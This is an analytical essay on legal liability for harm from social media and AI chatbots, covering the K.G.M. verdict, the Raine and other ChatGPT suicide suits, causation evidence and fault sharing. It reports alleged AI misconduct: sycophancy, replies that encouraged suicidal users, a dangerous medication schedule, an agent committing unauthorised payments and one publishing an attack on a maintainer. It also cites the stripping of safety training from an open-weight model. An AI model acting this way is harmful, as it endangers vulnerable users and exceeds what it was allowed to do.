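A claimant can show that a harm was foreseeable without proving that anyone at the company knew of the danger, but internal research showing that they did is the best evidence she can have. According to a Meta memo shown to jurors in the K.G.M. trial, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Instagram's minimum age was 13, but Meta could hardly call use by 11-year-olds unforeseeable when its own staff had measured it.

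Complaints are weaker evidence. A service with a billion users receives complaints about everything, so the company can learn little from a single letter but a lot from hundreds of similar reports. A company that never counted those reports can still be liable if a reasonable one would have.

Test results can help either the claimant or the company, as OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows. The company's evaluations and its trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for flattery, and it launched the update anyway. A claimant could say that the testers had warned the company, while OpenAI could say that it had tested the model and reasonably relied on the favourable results.

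On that point, the claimant would have the stronger argument, because flattery was a known problem. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had found it in all five AI assistants tested, and that people sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. A developer who trains a model on users' approval should therefore expect more flattery. It is less clear whether the developer should also expect a suicide or a psychotic episode. Lawyers can describe the general nature of an injury broadly or narrowly, and that choice often decides the case.

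### Whether an app is a product

Claims for strict product liability also raise the old question of whether software is a product. The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service.

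In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the product liability claims go ahead. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. One defect Garcia alleged was that the app did not confirm users' ages. In Conway's view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, so Garcia could sue over the design even though the conversations consisted of words.

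Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it had caused the death. She also did not settle how to treat a chatbot's flattery, which is hard to classify because the compliment itself is expression, but the training that makes a model flatter people looks like design. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury tried the case and no appeals court reviewed her ruling. Other judges are free to disagree with it.

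Judges handling the social media cases had already taken different approaches. In October 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases in Los Angeles, rejected the strict product liability claims but allowed the negligence claims. A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases from Oakland, considered how closely each disputed feature resembled a tangible product rather than classifying whole platforms.

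K.G.M. therefore went to trial on negligence and negligent failure to warn. The jury did not decide whether social media apps should be treated as defective products, though Michigan Public reported that it had found they should. It also did not decide whether strict liability applies to digital products, though the law firm Hollingsworth LLP sees in the verdict a willingness to apply it. Negligence applies to both products and services, so a claimant who can prove carelessness may never need to establish that software is a product, a requirement that has long protected software companies.

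### The trial of K.G.M.

K.G.M., or Kaley, was 20 when the case reached a jury. She started using YouTube at six. She joined Instagram at 11 according to Michigan Public, or at nine according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which both settled before the trial.

Her lawyers attacked infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, comparing these features to a "digital casino". Because of Section 230, jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos she had seen. She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, compared herself with others, and withdrew from her friends and family. Over about five weeks, the jury also heard from therapists, engineers and executives, including Meta's chief executive, Mark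 Zuckerberg.

The plaintiff's case relied heavily on Meta's internal documents. According to one, Meta had to "bring them in as tweens" to win with teenagers. The Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial* lists others that reportedly came up during Zuckerberg's questioning, including a 2018 presentation about keeping underage users and a 2019 report for Instagram in which teenagers described their use in terms that suggested compulsion. Zuckerberg said that her lawyer was mischaracterising the documents, which is a real risk when lawyers choose a few sentences from a company's files. Testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), which is hostile to the companies, quotes a Meta employee as calling Instagram "a drug" and the staff "basically pushers". The remark is damaging, but it could be a serious warning, a bitter joke or both.

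The dispute about beauty filters is closer to the question a court has to answer. Meta had temporarily banned the filters, which some employees warned could harm teenage girls, but Zuckerberg lifted the ban. He told the jury that the evidence "wasn't clear enough to support limiting people's expression", according to Reuters' *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026). His decision was a risk-utility judgment, which a company sometimes has to make before the evidence is clear. But Meta could have kept the ban for minors while it found out more, with little effect on adults.

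Meta mainly argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a turbulent and abusive home. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media, and that she had averaged about a minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. She did not have to prove that the apps were the only cause because, as Thomson Reuters (2026) explains, negligence need only be a substantial factor in the harm.

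The jury answered seven questions about Meta, set out in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026):

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to a minor who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
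5. Did Meta fail to warn adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have given a warning or instructions for safe use?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming her?

After more than 40 hours of deliberation over nine days, the jury answered yes to all seven questions. It reached the same conclusions about YouTube. Two jurors consistently disagreed with the other ten, but K.G.M. needed only nine votes on each question.

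None of the questions was about a particular feature, so the jurors did not have to say whether infinite scroll was careless by itself, only in combination with notifications, or only for children under 13. They also did not have to identify an acceptable design. Meta therefore knows from the verdict that Instagram was unreasonably dangerous to at least one child, but not what to change. Executives in the 1983 study that Goldberg and Zipursky cite complained that they could not tell from lawsuits over ordinary products what to change either.

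The jury set compensatory damages at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google. It also found by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one, that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed it to add punitive damages. K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jurors a jar of M&Ms in which each sweet stood for a billion dollars of the companies' worth. They awarded another $3 million, and one juror said afterwards that they had wanted the companies "to feel it". Meta's total came to $4.2 million and Google's to $1.8 million. In January Meta had expected to invest at least $115 billion in 2026, or about $4.2 million every 20 minutes.

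The amount matters because K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test case that a court tries first to see how juries respond to similar claims. More than 3,000 such claims are before Kuhl's court. If each resulted in a $6 million award, the total would exceed $18 billion, though many are probably weaker than hers.

### After the verdict

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June 2026. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused K.G.M.'s harms "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She made a similar finding about YouTube.

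YouTube had also argued that nothing showed it believed its service was harming young people, so it could not have consciously disregarded the danger. That is a serious objection to punitive damages, which require much more than carelessness. Kuhl answered that substantial evidence showed YouTube had put its profits above minors' safety, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents the plaintiff. But a company can put profit first without believing it is hurting anyone, and an appeals court may want stronger evidence of what YouTube believed.

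Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July. Both companies say that Section 230 and the First Amendment protect them, so an appeals court could overturn the verdict without deciding whether the designs were careless.

The next plaintiff, a Florida boy known as R.K.C., settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, and dropped his case against Meta on 22 July, days before jury selection. Meta paid him nothing. According to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), Meta's lawyers said that he had opened his accounts about six months before suing and spent an average of 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram. If those figures are correct, it would be hard to attribute much of his alleged harm to infinite scroll.

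Kuhl scheduled another trial for late October, with two teenage girls as plaintiffs. They said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at around nine. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta settled with one girl days before the trial and with the other after jury selection had begun, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November. By then Meta had also agreed to settle with nearly every state.

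K.G.M.'s is therefore still the only verdict in the Los Angeles cases. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes law professor Eric Goldman, who says that settling the bellwethers defeats their purpose because the parties lose the sample they need to value the other claims. Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win, to avoid the risk of a massive verdict. If he is right, the settlements are better evidence that the companies fear juries than that their designs were careless.

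### The case for the companies

Most people who use Instagram or YouTube come to no serious harm. This affects what counts as a reasonable alternative design, though it doesn't make the existing one safe. Suppose ten million teenagers use autoplay and it seriously harms 1,000 of them. The other 9,999,000 may find it convenient, and removing it altogether would take it away from them too. If autoplay were instead off by default, anyone who wanted it could turn it on in a few seconds. A company that refused to make that change would therefore be in a much weaker position than one that refused only to remove autoplay.

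The companies also say that people spend time on their apps because they like them. At the trial, Zuckerberg asked why users who were having a bad time would "keep using the product". Poor self-control is part of the answer, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that it explains less than a third of adults' social media use. Good novels and video games are hard to put down too, so a court that treated holding someone's attention as careless in itself would have trouble limiting liability. The claim is more convincing against features that keep children using an app when they want to stop, especially if the company knows this from its own research.

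Companies now face liability for their designs "even if the law doesn't spell out exact design requirements", according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments*. No statute told Meta how to design a feed, for example. Negligence law generally works this way, and drivers take reasonable care without a rule for every situation. But feed designers have less guidance than drivers, who have had a century to learn what juries consider reasonable, because the only verdict on feeds so far doesn't name a feature.

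The companies' best argument is probably that hindsight makes harm seem more foreseeable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, told participants about a city that had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those who judged the decision in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. A majority of those who learned that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Jurors in a case like K.G.M.'s also know that a young woman was injured before they consider whether anyone should have foreseen it.

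Hindsight bias is a worse problem under strict product liability in California, because *Barker* expressly lets a jury use hindsight when it judges a design. In a negligence case, the jury is supposed to consider only what the company knew or should have known at the time. Internal documents reduce the bias, since Meta's employees wrote theirs before anyone had heard of K.G.M. But they don't eliminate it, because somebody in any large company has warned about almost everything, and juries see only the warnings that came true.

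## Proving causation and dividing the blame

A company that designs a product carelessly is liable only to people hurt by that carelessness. Investigators can examine a car's brakes after a crash, but depression is harder to trace to a product because it has many causes and was common before smartphones.

### Two questions of cause

A claimant who blames a product for an illness has to prove general causation, meaning that the product can cause that illness, and specific causation, meaning that it caused hers. Sometimes the same facts nearly prove both. Mesothelioma, a rare cancer, seldom has any cause other than asbestos, so a retired shipyard worker who has it needs little more evidence. Depression has many possible causes, so a depressed teenager who uses Instagram needs much more evidence to prove that the app caused her illness.

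American courts developed these rules largely in cases about drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), two families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness. A federal appeals court held that the families had to show statistically that the drug more than doubled the risk. Let RR be the risk among people who took a drug divided by the risk among those who did not. The chance that the drug caused a particular user's injury is roughly (RR − 1)/RR. That chance is above one half, or "more likely than not", only when RR is above 2. If a drug raises the risk from 10 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000, for example, RR is 1.5 and the chance is one third.

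Under this rule, the maker of a moderately dangerous product owes nothing, even though at an RR of 1.5 the product caused a third of the injuries among its users. But the formula describes an average user, and evidence about a particular person can make it much more or less likely that the product caused their injury.

To decide whether a defendant's carelessness injured a particular person, courts usually ask whether she would have escaped the injury without it. This test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the injury. If two careless campers start fires that merge and burn down a house, each can truthfully say that the other fire would have destroyed it anyway. Juries in California therefore decide whether the carelessness was a "substantial factor", meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The two tests give the same answer in most cases, but they could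 differ for a teenager who spent four hours a day on each of two apps, because either app alone might have been enough to injure her.

### What the experiments found

Researchers can test general causation by paying a random selection of people to stop using a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues did this with 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated their accounts for four weeks scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about 4% of the others.

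Two much larger trials, run with Meta's cooperation before the 2020 election, covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) compares people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who deactivated for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect, which fits the claims of many plaintiffs. But the researchers treated that breakdown as exploratory, so it is only suggestive evidence.

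Effects may be larger in people who are already unwell. Davis and Goldfield (2025) studied 220 Canadian students aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Students limited to an hour a day of social media on their phones for three weeks improved more than the others. But they knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel better. Every trial of this kind has the same problem, because participants can tell whether their social media use is being limited.

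Reviews of the smaller experiments disagree. Ferguson (2024) combined 27 of them and found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who think social media is a major cause of teenage depression, replied that he had mixed day-long breaks from social media with breaks of several weeks. In their reanalysis, very short breaks tended to make people feel worse, perhaps because of withdrawal, while those of a week or more tended to help.

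Facebook opened to American colleges one after another, so *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) could compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that did not. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect that other research attributes to losing a job. The study captures the effect of a whole community joining, which a trial that removes a few people from a network cannot measure. But Facebook in 2005 had no infinite scroll or short videos, so the effect of today's platforms may differ.

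According to a court filing by school districts suing Meta, reported by Reuters in November 2025, the company ran its own experiment, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. Meta ended the project and did not publish the results. A company spokesman said the method was flawed, and some staff had suspected that news coverage of Facebook influenced the participants. That objection is reasonable, but Meta could have answered it by running a better study. The episode is probably stronger evidence that Meta knew of a possible danger than that the danger was real, because the published trials are far larger.

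### Small averages and grave harms

An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse, or that 3% of people become worse by two standard deviations, a serious decline, while the other 97% are unaffected. A trial that reports only the average cannot distinguish between these cases. It can also miss harm to some users if others benefit enough to offset it.

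A small uniform shift matters across a large population. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the worst-off 5% of people count as severely depressed. If a platform worsens everyone's score by 0.06 standard deviations, the share rises to about 5.65%, or 6,500 more people for every million users. Those people would be real victims of the platform, but the relative risk (RR) would be only 1.13. For a severely depressed user chosen at random, the chance that she would not be severely depressed without the platform would be about 12%, so she would lose if the statistics were her only evidence.

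The experiments therefore make it plausible that social media can harm mental health, but they do not show whom it harmed. They also measure the effect of a few weeks without an app, mostly among adults, and not the effect of starting to use one at the age of nine. A claimant has to supply evidence from her own history, such as when her symptoms began, whether they eased when she lost her phone, and what else was happening at home. The jury found for K.G.M. despite Meta's evidence about her family, but another jury could weigh a similar childhood differently.

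### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Chatbots leave much better records. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed on their behalf, contains seven claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and one is under California's law against unfair business practices. The other two are a wrongful death claim, which compensates a family for its own loss, and a survival action, which continues the claims Adam could have brought himself.

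According to his parents, Adam started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it. They say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. They blame two changes at OpenAI. In May 2024, days before it launched GPT-4o, the company allegedly replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose sharply after the second change, but the timing is weak evidence that the change caused the increase, because a boy whose depression was deepening might have written more anyway.

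One alleged exchange bears directly on the but-for test. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. A jury that believes this can easily imagine that a parent would otherwise have found out in time. By contrast, if ChatGPT gave him factual information, OpenAI could argue that he would have found it elsewhere.

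In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it. News reports at the time said OpenAI also accused him of breaking its terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards.

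These defences differ in strength. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway. They do not excuse OpenAI if he would have lived without ChatGPT's influence, since under the "thin skull" rule a defendant must accept an unusually vulnerable victim as he is. The 100 directions to seek help could persuade a jury that the product had safeguards to protect him, but they also suggest that it detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversations. According to the family's original complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. The breach of terms seems to me the weakest argument on causation, because OpenAI could easily have foreseen that a teenager would use ChatGPT without showing his parents the terms.

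### How common such conversations are

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so those figures come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

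A list of users who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot cannot prove general causation, because among so many users some would have died by suicide anyway. The World Health Organization puts suicides at more than 720,000 a year, or about 9 for every 100,000 people. At that rate, about 1,400 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

Better evidence is scarce, since no researcher could ethically test whether a chatbot drives people to suicide. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not control how much each person used it, so lonely people may have used it more. Families can also compare the chatbot to a person. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her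 boyfriend to kill himself, so courts have already accepted that words can cause a suicide.

### The coordinated cases

In February 2026 a judge coordinated twelve suits from around California, including the one by Raine's parents, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and Raine's parents opposed it. Coordination spares a company from fighting the same dispute in several courts, but it can delay the case of a family that filed early. The order paused all the cases until a new judge took over.

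The original request covered eight of the suits. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, five of them concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. In four, the plaintiffs rely on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and hope that a breach will automatically prove negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts that Zane Shamblin, the 23-year-old, told ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time, and that it allegedly answered with a farewell ending "you did good". If he had already decided to end his life, his parents will need evidence from earlier conversations to prove causation, even if a jury finds that reply appalling.

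Judge Ethan Schulman oversees the cases and in August appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None had gone to a jury, and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

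Charbel Habib, one of the newer plaintiffs, is the father of Mathias, who died in Lebanon in April 2026 at age 15. Habib told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek idea of living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes these conversations taught Mathias to expect suffering. A gradual change in a boy's outlook is harder to attribute to a chatbot than a decision to hide his plans. The request for coordination had also stressed that the first eight cases involved the same version of ChatGPT. Mathias died a year after Adam, so experts may have to examine a different model.

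The same court system will also hear cases with a clearer causal mechanism. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Doctors know that stopping such medicine can kill, so the main dispute about causation should be whether she followed the schedule.

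One event can raise different legal questions for different victims. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions (Fortune, 2025). His own estate sued in federal court about three weeks later. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit, partly because the alleged harms differed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both estates must prove that ChatGPT worsened his delusions. But a jury could hold his conduct against his estate, while his mother did nothing that could reduce her damages.

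### Dividing the damages

Juries often find several parties at fault for one injury, and the rules for dividing the damages can matter more than the verdict. Suppose a robber who has no money to pay damages uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a shopkeeper. The shopkeeper loses $400,000 in earnings and medical bills and suffers pain that the jury values at $600,000. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the robber, 25% to the chatbot's deployer, 10% to its developer and 5% to the shopkeeper for leaving a door unlocked.

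| Rule | What the shopkeeper can collect | The most the developer could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each defendant pays only its own share | $350,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability: any defendant can owe the full award | $950,000 | $950,000 |
| California's mixture: joint for financial losses, several for pain | $590,000 | $440,000 |
| Contributory negligence: a victim at fault gets nothing | $0 | $0 |

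The first three rows assume comparative fault, which reduces the shopkeeper's damages by his own 5% share of the fault. Most states use some version of it, though many deny all damages to a victim whose share reaches 50% or 51%. A developer that pays more than its share can seek repayment from the others, but it will get nothing from the robber.

Several liability can undo the incentive that damages are supposed to create. The hypothetical chatbot company from earlier could prevent $60 million of harm with a $30 million filter. If juries assigned 90% of the fault to penniless criminals, the company would owe only $6 million without the filter, so it would leave the filter out. Joint and several liability would make it liable for the full $60 million. But a company with 1% of the fault may then have to pay almost everything, and a sympathetic jury may find that 1% only because the company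 is rich. This objection is serious when the evidence of carelessness is thin. It is weaker when the evidence is good, because the company's carelessness was a cause of the whole injury, and either the company or the victim has to bear the share that the criminal can't pay.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided fault for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and admitted that he was not watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not suited to and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

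In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million because Florida uses several liability. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total, more than the full compensatory award, even though it bore the smaller share of the fault.

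### When somebody else commits the crime

McGee was careless but did not mean to hurt anyone. A deliberate act by another person can break the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Courts make an exception when the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's keys in the street cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar who uses them.

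Courts traditionally treated suicide as an act that broke the chain of causation, except when the victim was in custody or the defendant had brought on the victim's mental illness. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. OpenAI could argue that it owes its users no greater duty than a pastor owes his congregation. Adam's parents could answer that they allege ChatGPT made matters worse, not just that it failed to save him.

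The Florida State University case raises the same problem with a criminal. If the gunman would have attacked the campus anyway, ChatGPT's alleged advice about the time of day could still be a but-for cause of the death of one man, who might not have been there an hour later. But advice that only changed who died would be an odd basis for damages. The widow's case is much stronger if the answers helped the gunman find a crowd or use the weapon.

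If she wins, Florida's rules on fault may matter as much as they did in *Benavides*. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the state's Supreme Court held that a store with careless security could not reduce its share of the damages by assigning fault to the gunman who shot a customer. Legislators changed that rule in 2023, but only for claims against owners and operators of property. If the old rule still covers other defendants, OpenAI might have to pay the gunman's share of her damages as well as its own.

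OpenAI pleads ignorance in Florida, but that defence would be harder to make in the suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The plaintiffs allege that public relations officials overruled safety staff who wanted to refer the shooter's account to the authorities (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI disputes their account of its decisions. According to the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the company has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised. Even if the staff did raise the alarm, the families must show that the police would probably have acted on a referral in time.

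### Blaming the machine

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the system's autonomy as a defence. Other defences remain available, so OpenAI can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. Colorado has gone further, but only for discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. From January 2027, courts will divide liability in these cases between the developer and deployer according to their relative fault.

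Neither law can stop jurors from privately blaming the AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign that blame, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

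About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. In the manuscript case, three of them first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One later gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another cut the AI's share to zero and the deployer's to 30%, and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%, so the victim would have lost more compensation because of something the AI did.

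How common this "leakage" is depends on where the blame should go. If the deployer should absorb all of it, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 responses (73%), compared with 26 of 95 (27%) if everyone's share should grow in proportion. The lower figure is the better measure of bias, since a juror who keeps the same relative shares has not become harsher toward any one party. The participants also read short descriptions without lawyers or fellow jurors, and the researchers first invited them to blame the AI, which no real verdict form does.

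In the last stage, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money. Some learned a rule with a threshold, such as one that makes a deployer liable for the full award once its fault reaches 51%. Only 10 of 258 responses from these participants crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, but explained the change by assuming something about the deployer's promises that was not in the case. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely impose joint and several liability on careless deployers and users of generative AI. But their estimate for the 51% rule is compatible with an effect of up to 15 percentage points, so the study does not rule out a fair amount of strategic blame. Joint liability also does not help when the AI's blame shifts to the victim,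 as it did in 23 of the 97 responses.

### Agents and models that anyone can run

Dividing fault is harder when an AI agent chooses its own steps. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the outreach but not the payment, and the developer could not have predicted that deal.

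Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find the point where the agent departed from its task. If a person controls each step, ordinary product liability applies. If the agent plans how to reach a goal the person set, a court can borrow the rules for independent contractors, which depend on who controlled the work. If the agent does something nobody asked for, the closest analogy is an employee who leaves his assigned work to pursue his own business, and strict product liability may apply. Developers would have a duty to make agents check the limits of their instructions, seek confirmation and keep usable records.

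The proposal suits the Davos case, where a log would show that the agent never asked Heyneman about the money. It is less helpful when instructions are vague. In another of Yao's examples, an agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to write code and blog, and had not read the post. A log could establish who typed what, but not whether that permission covered an attack on a stranger. Actions may be even harder to trace when many agents build on one another's work, as OpenAI's did in the break-in at Hugging Face.

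Victims also need access to the logs. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat records of a man she accused of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order was possible because OpenAI had the conversations on its servers.

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer has no such records, and the user can delete his own. The user may also have altered the model. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) describes removing the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200. A manufacturer is not usually liable for a danger that someone else added after the sale, but it may be if the alteration was foreseeable, and after such demonstrations the removal of safety training plainly is. The developer may have a better defence on causation.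 If a criminal could have done the same thing with a rival's model, the victim will struggle to show that the harm would not have happened without this release. If he wiped his computer, she may not even be able to prove which model he used.

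## Legal protection for speech and for content posted by others

A company whose carelessly designed product injures someone can still owe nothing if the law protects the conduct behind the injury. American companies rely mainly on Section 230, which covers content that other people provide, and the First Amendment, which covers speech. Social media companies usually invoke both, but a company whose model writes its own answers may have only the First Amendment.

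### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 because of two lawsuits over defamation (false statements that damage someone's reputation). In 1991 a court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a newsletter it carried, because it had little control over the contents and no reason to know they were false. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy, a rival service, as the publisher of a user's post because Prodigy had removed some other offensive messages. Together, the rulings gave services a reason not to moderate at all, since removing some posts could make them liable for those they left up.

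Under the statute, nobody may treat an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) sets out three conditions for this protection. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, which includes almost any website or app. Someone else must have provided the information at issue, and the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

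Suppose a user of a review site falsely writes that a dentist steals painkillers from her patients. The dentist can sue the user but not the site, even if she told the site that the post was false and it ignored her. A federal appeals court established this in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), reasoning that services would otherwise delete whatever anyone complained about.

Under Section 230, information can have more than one provider, and a company counts as a provider if it is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, required users to state their sex and sexual orientation by choosing from a list of answers. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory profiles. Section 230 did not protect the site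 from claims over those answers, but it did protect it from claims over what users wrote in a blank comments box.

Companies also remain responsible for their own statements. Massachusetts accuses Meta of assuring the public that Instagram was safe while Meta's own studies showed otherwise. Section 230 does not bar that claim, because the assurances came from Meta.

### Infinite scroll

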